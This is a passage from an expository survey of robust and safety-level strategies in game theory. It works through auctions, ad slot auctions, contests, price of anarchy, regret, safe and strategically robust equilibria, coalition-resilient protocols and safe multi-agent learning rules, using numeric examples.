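The guarantee here depends on each of the n − 1 other agents sending only one request, to one provider. A hostile user who could pose as a thousand users would push the payoff far below the guarantee.

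### Bidding without trusting the other bidders

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Tennenholtz considers n bidders, each with a private valuation, which is the most it would pay. The valuations are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and everyone knows this. In equilibrium, a bidder with valuation v bids (1 − 1/n)v. It wins if all n − 1 rivals have lower valuations, which happens with probability vⁿ⁻¹. A win gains it v/n, so its expected gain is vⁿ/n.

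Now suppose the rivals may bid anything up to their own valuations. The worst they can do is to bid exactly their valuations. A bid of b then wins with probability bⁿ⁻¹ and gains v − b, and the product is largest at b = (1 − 1/n)v. The safest bid is the equilibrium bid itself, even though the auction is not a zero-sum game. Its guarantee is

((n − 1)v/n)ⁿ⁻¹ × v/n,

and dividing this by the equilibrium payoff leaves ((n − 1)/n)ⁿ⁻¹.

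The 2002 paper prints the exponent as n. This must be a slip, because the paper also states that the fraction is at least 1/e, and with exponent n it would always be below 1/e. With exponent n − 1, the fraction is 1/2 for two bidders and 0.39 for ten, and it falls towards 1/e (about 0.37) as the number of bidders grows. The bound is then correct, and the theorem that an e-competitive strategy exists still holds.

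The definition requires a single strategy that works for every number of agents, n, but the right bid depends on n. Tennenholtz avoids this problem by replacing the auction with an equivalent one in which bidders report their valuations and the winner pays (1 − 1/n) times its report. Reporting truthfully is then both the equilibrium and the safest strategy for any n.

An ordinary bidder in this auction who plays safe still earns the full equilibrium payoff if its rivals follow the equilibrium. The factor e measures the damage that rivals could do by bidding above their equilibrium bids, and no other choice of bid would reduce that damage.

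The assumptions are much stronger than in the provider game, though. The bidder has to know the distribution of its rivals' valuations. If they are all close to 1, a bidder with a valuation of 0.9 can't guarantee itself any profit. The bidder also has to trust that no rival bids above its valuation. Tennenholtz justifies this by pointing out that such bids are dominated. That is a good reason to ignore them when computing an equilibrium, but a poor one when the guarantee is meant to hold against faulty software and irrational opponents, because one rival who always bids 1 reduces it to zero.

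Later work on bidding relaxes the first assumption and usually also drops the comparison with equilibrium. *Robust Bidding in First-Price Auctions* studies a bidder who knows only its own valuation, rules out the environments it believes will not occur, and looks for a bid that does well in all the others. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) study auctions of several units, such as those for electricity, and find the bids that minimise the bidder's largest possible loss, measured against the best bid it could have made. They have formulas only for simple cases, such as demand for two units, but can compute the bids numerically in general.

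In *Beyond Truthful Reporting*, Chenxi Xu and Saša Pekeč of Duke University have the bidder specify a set of plausible rival bids and maximise its worst payoff over that set. *When “Tell the Truth” Isn’t the Best Strategy*, from the Fuqua School of Business, gives the example of an advertising slot worth $10 to a small business whose competitors usually bid between $4 and $7. If they stay in that range, a bid just above $7 in a first-price auction guarantees a gain of nearly $3, whereas a bid of $10 wins the slot but gains nothing. The bidder needs only the range of rival bids, not their probabilities, but the guarantee fails if a rival bids above that range, for example $8.

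Pekeč overstates the case for shading when he tells small advertisers that it is "always better" than bidding their true value. In a second-price auction for a single slot, the winner pays the runner-up's bid, so shading never reduces the price the winner pays and sometimes loses the slot.

### Advertising slots: when rivals are just behind

Search engines use position auctions to sell several ad slots at once. Slots with more clicks go to higher bidders, and each winner pays, per click, the next-highest bid. Tennenholtz reported in 2008 that the ratio depends sharply on what bidders know about each other's valuations. If all valuations are public, the ratio can come close to N, the number of bidders, so the guarantee can be nearly worthless in a large auction. If valuations are private and uniformly distributed, the ratio is e when clicks fall exponentially from slot to slot. When clicks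 fall linearly, it is 2N/(N − 1), which approaches 2 as N grows.

An advertiser's guarantee can be well below what it earns in equilibrium. Suppose three slots get 100, 10 and 1 clicks, and three advertisers value a click at 10, 9.9 and 9. If the two rivals bid their valuations, the first advertiser can buy 100 clicks at 9.9 each, 10 clicks at 9 each, or 1 click for nothing. Each option earns it 10, which is its safety level provided rivals never bid above their valuations. But in one equilibrium, the three bid 10, 9.72 and 8.10. The first advertiser then buys 100 clicks at 9.72 each and earns 28, which is 2.8 times its guarantee.

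To see where N comes from, suppose the agent has the highest valuation v, its rivals have valuations v₂ to v_N in falling order, and slot s gets xₛ clicks, with v_{N+1} and x_{N+1} equal to zero. A bid of vₛ₊₁ secures slot s or better at no more than vₛ₊₁ per click, so the guarantee G is the largest value of (v − vₛ₊₁)xₛ over all slots. In the equilibrium above, the agent's payoff is the sum of (v − vₛ₊₁)(xₛ − xₛ₊₁) over all slots. No term exceeds G, so the sum is at most N × G. If each slot gets far fewer clicks than the one above, every term can be almost as large as G. With linear clicks the terms are smaller, and the sum is at most G × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), or 2.93G for ten bidders.

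This ceiling applies to symmetric equilibria, in which no bidder would rather have another slot at the price its holder pays. An advertiser can earn much more in other Nash equilibria. If the second advertiser bids 8.10 and the third bids nothing, nobody gains by deviating, and the first advertiser earns 190, or 19 times its guarantee. The ratio of the best equilibrium payoff to the guarantee therefore depends on which equilibria are counted.

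The better ratios with private valuations don't mean that a bidder gains from knowing less. With public valuations, the bound has to hold for every combination of valuations, including those in which the rivals' valuations sit just below the agent's at the spacing that hurts it most. With private valuations, the guarantee and the equilibrium payoff are both averages over random draws, and such combinations are rare. The favourable ratios therefore depend on the uniform distribution. Advertisers in one trade who all earn about the same from a customer may be much closer to the bad case.

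### Competing for other people's effort

An agent may distrust its direct competitor and still be willing to predict how a crowd of customers or workers will respond. *Competition Among Contests* (Lavi and Shiran-Shvarzbard, 2020) analyses a guarantee for this case. Two organisers offer prizes for work, as on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, and n contestants divide their effort between the two contests or keep some of it as leisure. The first organiser has a share t of the total prize money and wants as much effort as possible. Its safety level is the least effort it receives over all contests the rival might design and all equilibria among the contestants.

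The policy splits the prize equally among contestants who put their entire effort into the organiser's contest and pays the others nothing. If contestants are risk-averse about prizes, the guaranteed share of all available effort approaches t as the number of contestants grows. The organiser can't guarantee much more, since a rival who adopts the same policy secures close to 1 − t.

An organiser can guarantee itself less effort when contestants are risk-neutral. If they value a unit of prize and a unit of effort equally, an organiser with half the money can count on only 29.3% of the effort. This bound is tight because the rival can share its prize among everyone who does a token amount of work, which lets most contestants collect some money and keep nearly all their leisure. The rival then gets almost no work itself, so an organiser has less reason to expect this if its competitor wants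 results. The bound also improves as contestants value prizes more. If they value a unit of prize five times as much as a unit of effort, the paper's formula gives 45%.

An organiser may have no protection when there are few contestants. With two risk-neutral contestants who value prizes at 1.5 times effort, an organiser with a fifth of the money receives no effort if its rival uses the same policy, because both contestants go to the rival. It receives effort only if there are at least four contestants.

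Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2025), in *From monopoly to competition*, reach a stronger conclusion for several competing organisers and identical contestants. They find that the contests that would be best for a sole organiser also form an equilibrium among competing organisers. Under an assumption they consider very natural, these contests are dominant strategies, so an organiser does not need to compare guarantees with equilibria.

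### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists more often use another ratio, the price of anarchy, which is the total cost to all agents in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that a central planner could achieve. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced this comparison in 1999, and Tennenholtz presents his own ratio as a complement to it. The price of anarchy can help a planner decide whether to regulate traffic, but it doesn't measure what a driver can guarantee himself by his choice of road.

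*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) compares price-of-anarchy bounds with what an agent can guarantee itself. Suppose 100 agents each choose one of two identical machines, and each agent's cost is the number of agents on its machine. A planner would put 50 on each, for a cost of 50 per agent. An agent that chooses by coin toss has an expected cost of at most 50.5, whatever the others do. A well-known theorem caps the price of anarchy at 5/2 for a class of games that includes this one, which here allows an average cost of 125. If all 100 agents choose the same machine, each has a cost of 100, which is within the cap but almost twice the expected cost a coin toss would have guaranteed.

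Crowding onto one machine while another is empty is not an equilibrium, since anyone could move to the empty machine and pay 1. The example is an objection to calling every outcome within the cap "approximately optimal", as some papers do.

The two ratios can also differ widely for the same game. Piliouras and colleagues describe a game with two agents and two machines, where an agent alone on a machine has a cost of ε² and agents who share one have a cost of ε each. If ε = 0.01, both agents toss a coin in the mixed equilibrium and have an expected cost of 0.00505 each. A planner would put them on separate machines, at a cost of 0.0001 each, so the price of anarchy is 50.5, and it grows without limit as ε shrinks. But tossing a coin also guarantees an agent an expected cost of 0.00505 whatever the other agent does, which equals its cost in the worst equilibrium. That guarantee is still 50.5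 times the agent's cost in the best equilibrium, where the agents use different machines.

Piliouras and colleagues criticise the price of anarchy because it changes when a constant is added to every cost, even though the constant affects nobody's incentives. C-competitiveness has the same defect. An agent that can guarantee 50 when its equilibrium payoff is 100 has a ratio of 2. If it also receives a fixed fee of 900, the ratio drops to about 1.05, but its guarantee is still 50 below its equilibrium payoff. The ratio is informative only when zero has a real meaning, such as no service or no sale.

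Their analysis also shows that the provider results depend heavily on the form of the payoff. Suppose ten agents choose between two machines, and each agent's cost is the square of the number of users on its machine. An even split costs each agent 25. In the mixed equilibrium, where every agent tosses a coin, the expected cost is 32.5. But the lowest expected cost an agent can guarantee is 50.5, because all nine others may choose the same machine, and if the agent tosses a coin, its cost is then 100 half the time and 1 the other half. Uneven crowds help a randomising agent when the payoff is X/k, but hurt it when costs rise faster than the number of users. If the cost is the number of users raised to the power d, the guaranteed cost in a large crowd is about 2ᵈ⁻¹ times the equilibrium cost.

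Piliouras and colleagues prove that the mixed equilibrium's cost of 32.5 equals what they call the independent min-max safety cost, the most that nine opponents who randomise separately can inflict on an agent that responds to their mixes. An agent that has to commit first can't rely on this figure, because nine opponents who each always pick the first machine are also acting separately, and they bring the expected cost of a coin toss back to 50.5. The minimax theorem, which makes the order of commitment irrelevant against one opponent, doesn't extend to several opponents who randomise independently.

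## Which behaviour of others a guarantee should cover

Tennenholtz's guarantee for bidders in a first-price auction holds only if no rival bids above its own valuation. Whether a strategy counts as robust depends on which behaviour by others is considered and on how its results are judged. An agent that wants a high guaranteed payoff may need a different strategy from one that wants to avoid missing a large opportunity. Theorists' proposals range from guarding against any possible action to guarding against a few specific threats. Guarding against fewer behaviours usually allows a better guarantee, but other agents may then do something it doesn't cover.

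### Any behaviour, measured by payoff or by regret

The safety level covers every action available to the other agents, but it may not help the agent choose its own action. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction bid whole numbers from 0 to 10, and each has an even chance of winning a tie. The agent values the item at 8 and its rival values it at 5. If the rival can bid anything, it may bid 10, and the agent can't make a profit. Every bid from 0 to 8 therefore has a guaranteed profit of 0, so the safety level gives the agent no reason to prefer 4 to 0 or 8.

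Regret does distinguish between these bids. It is the gap between what the agent earned and what its best alternative would have earned against the same behaviour. Under the minimax regret rule, the agent picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Computer scientists use such rules for problems without an opponent, such as deciding when to change $100 into pounds while the exchange rate moves unpredictably. Tennenholtz applied the rule to games in *Rational Competitive Analysis* (2001).

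If the agent bids 4 and the rival bids 0, the agent earns 4 when a bid of 1 would have earned 7, so its regret is 3. If the rival bids 5, the agent loses the auction when a bid of 6 would have earned 2, so its regret is 2. The largest regret from a bid of 4 is 3. A bid of 3 does equally well, and no single bid does better. Tennenholtz divides all amounts by 10, so this is a regret of 3/10. His general formula gives 4/10, apparently because it doesn't account for the agent having to bid 1, not 0, to be sure of beating a rival who bids 0.

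In the provider game, guaranteed payoff and regret favour different mixes. An agent that picks fast with probability 0.4 is guaranteed 3.6, but if the other agent always picks slow, it earns 2.4 less than it could have. If it picks fast with probability p, its regret is p against fast and 4(1 − p) against slow. The larger of these is smallest at p = 0.8, where both are 0.8. This is also the mix from the symmetric equilibrium, though the agent can find it without assuming that anyone plays an equilibrium. With this mix, its guaranteed payoff falls from 3.6 to 3.2.

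An agent that can't survive on less than 3.5 should therefore ignore regret. Regret suits a designer who can absorb a modest loss and worries more about missed opportunities. A drawback is that a new option can change the agent's choice even if the agent never uses it, because that option may have been the best one in hindsight. Learning programs instead try to keep total regret low over many rounds.

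### Leaving out dominated actions

A rival that values the item at 5 has no good reason to bid 5 or more, since a bid of 4 is never worse and sometimes better. It also shouldn't bid 0, since a bid of 1 is never worse and is better whenever the agent bids 0 or 1. In rational competitive analysis, the agent deletes the rival's dominated actions and then minimises its own largest regret over those that remain, which here are bids of 1 to 4.

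| Agent's bid | Lowest payoff, rival bids 0–10 | Largest regret, rival bids 0–10 | Lowest payoff, rival bids 1–4 | Largest regret, rival bids 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The regret the agent must accept falls to 2/10, from 4/10 by Tennenholtz's formula and from 3/10 by direct count, and only a bid of 4 now achieves it. The safety level also becomes useful, because a bid of 5 always wins and guarantees a payoff of 3. The two criteria still lead to different bids, 5 for the highest guarantee and 4 for the least regret.

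This improvement requires the agent to know its rival's valuation. If the rival values the item at 9, it may sensibly bid 7, and the agent's bid of 5 then earns nothing.

How much the filter helps also depends on the auction. In a second-price auction it changes nothing, because an agent that bids its valuation never has regret. In a third-price auction, where the winner pays the third-highest bid, it removes all regret for everyone except the two bidders with the highest valuations. Bidding below one's valuation is dominated there, so any other bidder knows that at least two rivals will bid more than its own valuation, and that it would pay more than that valuation if it won.

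Repetition can make the filter almost useless. Tennenholtz shows that if two players repeat a game a fixed number of times, and each player's best payoff in that game is at least twice its second-best, the agent should ignore dominance until the last round. An action that makes no sense in a single round may make sense if the rival hopes the agent will reward it later. Similarly, a bidder might overbid today to scare off competitors tomorrow, and an agent that rules out such bids because they lose money today has misjudged what its rival wants.

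### Opponents who are usually rational

An agent may think its opponent is probably rational but not want to rely on that completely. Ganzfried proposes a compromise called safe equilibrium. With probability ε, the opponent does whatever hurts the agent most, and otherwise it plays a best response to the agent's strategy. The agent plays a best response to this mixture. With ε = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and with ε = 1 the agent plays its safety-level strategy.

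ε can be above zero even when the opponent is neither malicious nor stupid. Ganzfried points out that the opponent may assess the payoffs differently or have computed a different equilibrium. He proves that a safe equilibrium always exists, but that finding one when ε is below 1 is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

One of Ganzfried's examples is Chicken, in which two drivers head for a one-lane bridge from opposite sides. Both get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, each loses 10. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 0.9. Ganzfried finds that a driver can keep to this mix if ε is at most 0.1, but should always swerve if ε is higher. Going straight is better than swerving only if the other driver goes straight less than a tenth of the time.

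However, the idea doesn't determine which equilibrium to play. With ε = 0.05, another safe equilibrium has the agent always go straight and a rational opponent always swerve. The agent's expected payoff is then 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, which is more than it gets in the mixed equilibrium, but it crashes one time in twenty.

Ganzfried's other example is a game in which a defender protects one of three targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. The defender can use its Nash strategy up to ε = 0.314, its safety-level strategy from ε = 0.569, and a third strategy in between. From Ganzfried's payoffs, the Nash strategy guarantees the defender −3.06, the safety-level strategy −0.96 and the third strategy −1.77. But the defender's expected payoff in the Nash equilibrium is also −0.96, so this game is unprofitable, like Aumann's. The defender could use its safety-level strategy at every ε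 and expect no less than in the safe equilibrium. A stated probability of rationality is more useful in games like Chicken, where the safety level of −1 is well below the mixed equilibrium payoff of −0.1.

### Behaviour close to equilibrium

Another compromise is to guard against any behaviour close to what the others are expected to do. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) defines a strategically robust equilibrium, in which each agent chooses the strategy with the best worst-case payoff over all behaviour within a distance ε of the others' equilibrium strategies. The distance between two strategies depends on how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. With two actions, it can be the change in the probability of either action.

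In the symmetric equilibrium of this kind in the provider game, each agent picks fast with probability 0.8 − ε. An agent that expects this of its neighbour prepares for the neighbour to pick fast up to 80% of the time, the rate at which the agent is indifferent between the providers. When ε is 0.4 or more, both agents use the safety-level strategy.

Both agents earn more at intermediate values of ε than at either extreme. With ε = 0.2, each picks fast with probability 0.6 and expects 3.8, compared with 3.6 in the ordinary mixed equilibrium and 3.6 when both play safe. Each agent uses the fast provider less to guard against crowding, so they collide there less often. Each is still guaranteed 3.6 as long as the other picks fast at most 80% of the time.

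Lanzetti and colleagues call this effect "coordination via robustification" and find it in several standard games. In one, a worker chooses whether to shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. In the ordinary equilibrium, the worker shirks half the time and the employer inspects half the time. With ε = 0.2, both rates fall to 30%, which raises the worker's expected payoff from 5 to 5.6 and the employer's from −2.5 to −0.1.

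Robustness can also lower payoffs, as another example in the same paper shows. An autonomous car approaches a family waiting to cross the road. The car can maintain its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross.

| Robustness ε | Strategically robust equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Car maintains speed and family waits; car stops and family crosses; one mixed equilibrium |
| 0.03 to 0.11 | Car slows and family waits; car stops and family crosses; one mixed equilibrium |
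| 0.11 to 0.65 | Car slows and family waits |
| From 0.66 | Car stops and family waits |

The car loses little by slowing down if the family waits, and slowing down is better on average than maintaining speed even if the family crosses only 3% of the time. But when both sides are very cautious, the car stops and the family still waits, so neither moves. The benefit depends on choosing a suitable ε, which the theory doesn't provide. The provider game also keeps its pure equilibria when ε is small, so agents may still aim for different ones.

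Strategically robust equilibria exist whenever the usual conditions for a mixed Nash equilibrium hold, and in games with finitely many actions they are no harder to compute than Nash equilibria. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, 2026) extends the idea to agents that jointly steer a system over time, such as vehicles driving in a platoon. Each agent plans against an imaginary adversary who controls the other agents but pays a penalty for departing from their planned behaviour. When the penalty is very high, the result is ordinary equilibrium control. As the penalty falls, the result moves towards the worst-case control that engineers use against unknown disturbances.

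In Velasevic and colleagues' opening example, two controllers try to bring a deviation back to zero. Left alone, the deviation would grow by 5% per step. In equilibrium, the controllers together make it shrink by about 2% per step. If either controller's correction falls short of the plan by slightly more than two percentage points, the deviation grows again. Robustness gives the controllers more margin for such errors. Velasevic and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, enough robustness makes the equilibrium unique and easier to compute. In some of their simulations, robustness improves performance even when everyone behaves as planned.

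Other researchers combine robustness with risk aversion. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) illustrates why expected payoffs may not be enough by comparing a certain €1 with a lottery that loses €100 with probability 99/100 and wins €10,000 otherwise. Both are worth €1 on average, so an agent that cares only about its guaranteed expected payoff is indifferent between them. Lanzetti and colleagues report that Mazumdar and colleagues (2025) study players who are risk-averse and also make mistakes, and find that equilibria become easy to compute when players have enough of both traits.

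### Uncertain payoffs

All of these methods assume the agent knows its own payoffs. In 2006, Aghassi and Bertsimas proposed robust games for agents who know only a range of possible payoffs. Each agent plays a best response to the others' strategies, judging each of its options by the worst payoffs in that range. The agents need no probabilities for the different payoffs, but they still rely on one another to play the equilibrium.

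Suppose a lone user of the fast provider may get any speed from 5 to 6, and two users get half of that each. A higher speed never hurts the agents, so they prepare for the worst case, 5. In the symmetric robust equilibrium, each agent picks fast with probability 2/3 and expects at least 3.33. But if the other agent always picks fast, the speed an agent can be sure of expecting falls to 3. To protect itself against both the low speed and the other agent's choice, an agent would pick fast with probability 4/9, which guarantees an expected speed of 3.33 whatever the other agent does.

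If the lone user actually gets 6, two agents who follow the robust equilibrium average 3.78. This is again more than the 3.6 they would get if they knew the true speed and played the ordinary mixed equilibrium, so being pessimistic about the provider has the same effect here as distrusting the neighbour. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) examines more generally how equilibrium outcomes change as the range of possible payoffs widens.

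*Robust equilibria in continuous games* (2025) uses a confusingly similar name for a different property. It calls an equilibrium strategically robust if it remains an equilibrium after any sufficiently small change to the payoffs. The two pure equilibria of the provider game are robust in this sense, but the mixed one isn't, because its probabilities depend on the exact payoffs. This kind of robustness doesn't protect an agent whose neighbour picks the wrong provider.

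### Coalitions and faulty agents

Nash equilibrium requires only that no agent can gain by deviating alone. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, objects that it therefore doesn't account for coalitions or tolerate faulty or unexpected behaviour. This is a serious problem for computer networks, where one person may control several machines and other machines may break down.

Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern addressed both problems in 2006. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, define the conditions as follows:

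- A set of strategies is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k agents can deviate in a way that makes all its members better off. In the strong version, no deviation may benefit even one member.
- It is t-immune if no group of up to t agents, whatever they do, can lower the payoff of anyone outside the group.
- It is (k,t)-robust if it is t-immune and no coalition of up to k agents can gain by deviating, even with help from up to t others.

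A (1,0)-robust equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. *Gamu Blue* (2024) presents a software tool for such problems and uses the strong version of resilience, which makes sense if one member of a coalition can compel or bribe the rest.

Whether coalition members can communicate also matters. Abraham and colleagues describe a game in which a player can pass and earn 1, or guess another player's secret bit and earn 5 if right and −5 if wrong. The player passes because a blind guess earns 0 on average. If the other player can reveal the bit, both may gain. The definition therefore lets coalition members share what they know.

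The provider game shows how demanding these conditions are. If both agents play safe, each gets 3.6 whatever the other does, so the pair of strategies is 1-immune. It isn't an equilibrium, because either agent could earn 4.8 by always picking fast. The mixed equilibrium isn't 1-immune, because one agent can reduce the other's payoff to 3.2 without losing anything. With only two agents, (1,1)-robustness would require each agent's strategy to be best against everything the other could do, and neither provider is always the best choice.

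Immunity is also demanding in large groups. In the provider example with 101 agents, 61 use the fast provider and get 9.84 each. If one faulty agent moves there from the slow provider, the payoff for each of those 61 drops to 9.68. Most designers would accept a loss of 0.16, but t-immunity allows none. The conditions are more practical for protocols, since a designer can change the rules until the protocol satisfies them. Researchers have also developed programs that check related properties for a protocol's honest participants.

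Abraham and colleagues use (k,t)-robustness to study when agents can exchange messages instead of relying on a trusted third party, like the one that assigned agents to providers. The number of agents required depends on what else is available to them. The last column gives the smallest group that can tolerate one self-interested deviator and one faulty agent.

| What the agents have | Number of agents required | With k = t = 1 |
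|---|---|---|
| Private channels only | More than 3k + 3t | 7 |
| Known payoffs and a way to punish deviators | More than 2k + 3t | 6 |
| Cryptography | More than k + 3t | 5 |
| Cryptography and a trusted system of public keys | More than k + t | 3 |

In the last two cases, a deviator may still gain a tiny amount. Smaller groups may be enough in particular games, but Abraham and colleagues show that none of these limits can be lowered for all games.

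### Guarding only against profitable threats

A cautious agent might ignore faults and malice and guard only against others who would profit by hurting it. Iskakov, Iskakov and d'Aspremont (2018), in *Games for cautious players*, use this idea to define an equilibrium in secure strategies. A threat is a change of strategy by one player that raises its own payoff and lowers another's. In equilibrium, no player faces a threat. A player may still be able to gain without hurting anyone, but any such move would expose it to a threat that could leave it worse off than before the move.

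They illustrate this with a game that has no pure Nash equilibrium.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

At top-left, player 1 gets 1. Moving to bottom would raise this to 2 and benefit player 2 as well, but player 2 would then want to move to right, which would leave player 1 with 0. A cautious player 1 therefore stays at top-left.

The "secure" outcome is less secure than it sounds, because player 1 can guarantee an expected 4/3 by picking top two-thirds of the time. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, player 1 gets 4/3 and player 2 gets 1.5, so both do better than at the "secure" outcome. Player 1's caution makes sense here only if the player can't randomise or cares about the result of each play.

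Another of their examples is more troubling.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 9, 6 | 4, 5 |
| **Bottom** | 10, 7 | 8, 8 |

Top-left is an equilibrium in secure strategies, although bottom is better for player 1 in both columns. Player 1 avoids bottom because player 2 would then move to right, reducing player 1's payoff from 10 to 8, which is less than the 9 it gets at top-left. But this caution leaves player 1 with a guarantee of only 4, when bottom would guarantee 8. If player 2 picks right by mistake while player 1 plays top, player 1 gets only that 4.

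Equilibrium in secure strategies works better as a prediction for markets in which no pure equilibrium exists. In some insurance markets, an insurer could profit by offering everyone the same contract, until a competitor took its low-risk customers and left it with a loss. Iskakov and colleagues show that the standard contracts can form an equilibrium in secure strategies even when no Nash equilibrium exists. They obtain similar results for price competition and for contests in which players spend money to win a prize.

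### Why not simply predict the opponent?

A Bayesian may consider this caution misplaced. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to everything the others might do and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Kadane and Larkey (1982) argue in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that many of game theory's central distinctions, such as the one between zero-sum and other games, appear unimportant from this point of view. On this view, the agent should act on its beliefs about its opponent, and a worst-case rule leaves out most of them. If a neighbour has picked the slow provider on each of the last hundred days, an agent that still picks fast only 40% of the time is ignoring good evidence.

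John Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that rejecting game theory's solution concepts means "throwing away an important piece of information", namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that these concepts can help an agent form reasonable expectations even about players who are not fully rational. This is a good reason to consider an opponent's incentives, but a Bayesian can do that when assigning probabilities. Incentives also don't always yield a prediction, because in the provider game's mixed equilibrium the other agent does equally well with either provider.

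The two approaches are closer than this dispute suggests, and *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* (1983) describes them as "virtually first cousins". With two players, a safety-level strategy is also a best response to some belief about the opponent. In the provider game, the belief is that the neighbour picks fast with probability 0.8. A Bayesian can fairly ask why the agent should act as if it held this belief.

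Acting on a wrong belief can leave an agent with less than its safety level, especially if the opponent can anticipate the belief. Suppose that, in the hostile version of the provider game, the agent believes its opponent picks fast 75% of the time. Its best response is to always pick fast, which would earn 3.75 if the belief is right, 0.15 more than the safety level. If the opponent anticipates this and also always picks fast, the agent gets 3, which is 0.6 less than the safety level. If the agent instead believes the figure is 85%, its best response is to always pick slow. That would earn 0.1 more than the safety level if the belief is right, but could earn 1.6 less if the opponent exploits it. A modest error in the estimate can therefore lead to the opposite action and a much larger risk.

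An agent can account for this by considering how much it trusts its prediction. If the 75% estimate is right with probability c, and the opponent otherwise always picks fast, then always picking fast earns 3.75c + 3(1 − c). This beats 3.6 only if c is above 0.8. Restricted Nash response, an approach Ganzfried discusses, generalises this reasoning by assuming that the opponent follows the predicted strategy with a fixed probability and otherwise plays a best response to the agent. In the hostile provider game, the agent keeps to its safety-level strategy until that probability reaches 0.8, then switches to always picking fast. Larger games may allow useful compromises between these two approaches, and Ganzfried reports that some make an agent much less exploitable while giving up only a little of what it could win from a predictable opponent.

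## Learning rules that exploit weak opponents and keep a guarantee

When agents meet repeatedly, an agent can use an opponent's past choices to predict its next ones. Suppose the opponent in the hostile provider game has picked the slow provider in each of the first 100 rounds. If it does so for another 1,000 rounds, an agent that keeps playing its safety-level strategy will earn 2,400 less over those rounds than one that always picks the fast provider.

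But the opponent may be using the 100 rounds to lure the agent away from its safe strategy. That strategy earns 3.6 whichever provider the opponent picks, so the opponent loses nothing by picking slow while the agent plays safe. Once the agent switches to always picking fast, the opponent can do the same, and the agent gets 3 per round until it notices. If the agent then goes back to its safe strategy and starts counting again, the opponent can repeat the trick.

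In a single round, the agent can't escape this trade-off. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) analyzes it in matching pennies, where the agent wins 1 if two coins show the same side and loses 1 otherwise. Suppose the agent believes that its opponent will show heads, and shows heads itself with probability (1 + λ)/2. If the belief is right, the agent expects λ, which is 1 − λ below the maximum of 1. If the opponent shows tails, the agent expects −λ, which is 1 + λ below the maximum. The two shortfalls add up to 2 for every λ, so no strategy reduces one without raising the other. Repetition helps because the agent can begin with small departures from safe play, then make larger ones that risk only what it has already won.

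### Three demands on a learning rule

Early criteria for learning agents required their behaviour to settle down. In 2004, Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, argued that designers should look at payoffs instead. After a learning period, and with high probability, they want the agent's average payoff per round to meet three conditions, each to within a small tolerance ε:

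- Against any opponent from a class that the designer has chosen, the agent earns what a best response to that opponent would earn.
- Against a copy of itself, it earns at least its lowest payoff in any Nash equilibrium, leaving out equilibria that another equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other.
- Against everyone else, it earns at least its safety level.

Their own rule is for the simplest class, opponents who draw every action from the same fixed probabilities. It starts by bullying, which means committing to the strategy that would earn the agent most if the opponent played a best response. If the opponent's behaviour looks fixed, the agent switches to a best response to what it has seen. If not, it keeps bullying as long as that earns a good payoff, and otherwise responds to the opponent's recent play. Whenever its average payoff drops too far below the safety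 level, it plays the safety-level strategy for a while. The learning period is proportional to 1/ε³, so halving the tolerance ε makes it eight times as long.

Powers and Shoham tested the rule in a tournament of 200,000-round matches over a wide range of games. Its average payoff was higher than those of the other leading rules against every opponent except a copy of itself, against which it came a close second. Agents that always played their maximin strategy did poorly against opponents that never adapted. These averages cover only the last 20,000 rounds of each match, so they exclude any losses while the agents were learning in earlier rounds.

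The rule also gave way to bullies. In Powers and Shoham's example of Chicken, two drivers get 0 each if both dare and 2 each if both yield. If only one dares, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. An agent can guarantee itself 1, its safety level, by always yielding. An opponent that knows the agent will insist on this 1 can dare in every round and collect 4. The agent could discourage the bully only by daring back, and it would then earn 0 for as long as the bully kept daring. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, conclude that two rules with a safety guarantee can never be best replies to each other in this repeated game.

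Powers and Shoham deliberately did not require low regret against every opponent. In their example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and its victim 0. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. Against any fixed list of moves by the opponent, defecting earns more than cooperating, so an agent with low regret must end up defecting almost every time. Against tit-for-tat this earns about 1 per round, when steady cooperation would earn 3. Regret doesn't include this loss because it is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, but tit-for-tat would have cooperated if the agent had.

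Powers and colleagues also gave rules for a wider class of opponents, those whose next move depends on the last K rounds, as tit-for-tat's does. Chakraborty and Stone's *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (2010) presented a rule that needs only an upper limit on K, whereas the earlier work needed a set of such opponents chosen in advance. The agent keeps one model of the opponent for each possible memory length and plans ahead with the shortest model that longer ones don't improve on. It can therefore discover that cooperating now leads the opponent to cooperate later. Against copies of itself, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. This is a weaker requirement than Powers and Shoham's, because the equilibrium may give low payoffs.

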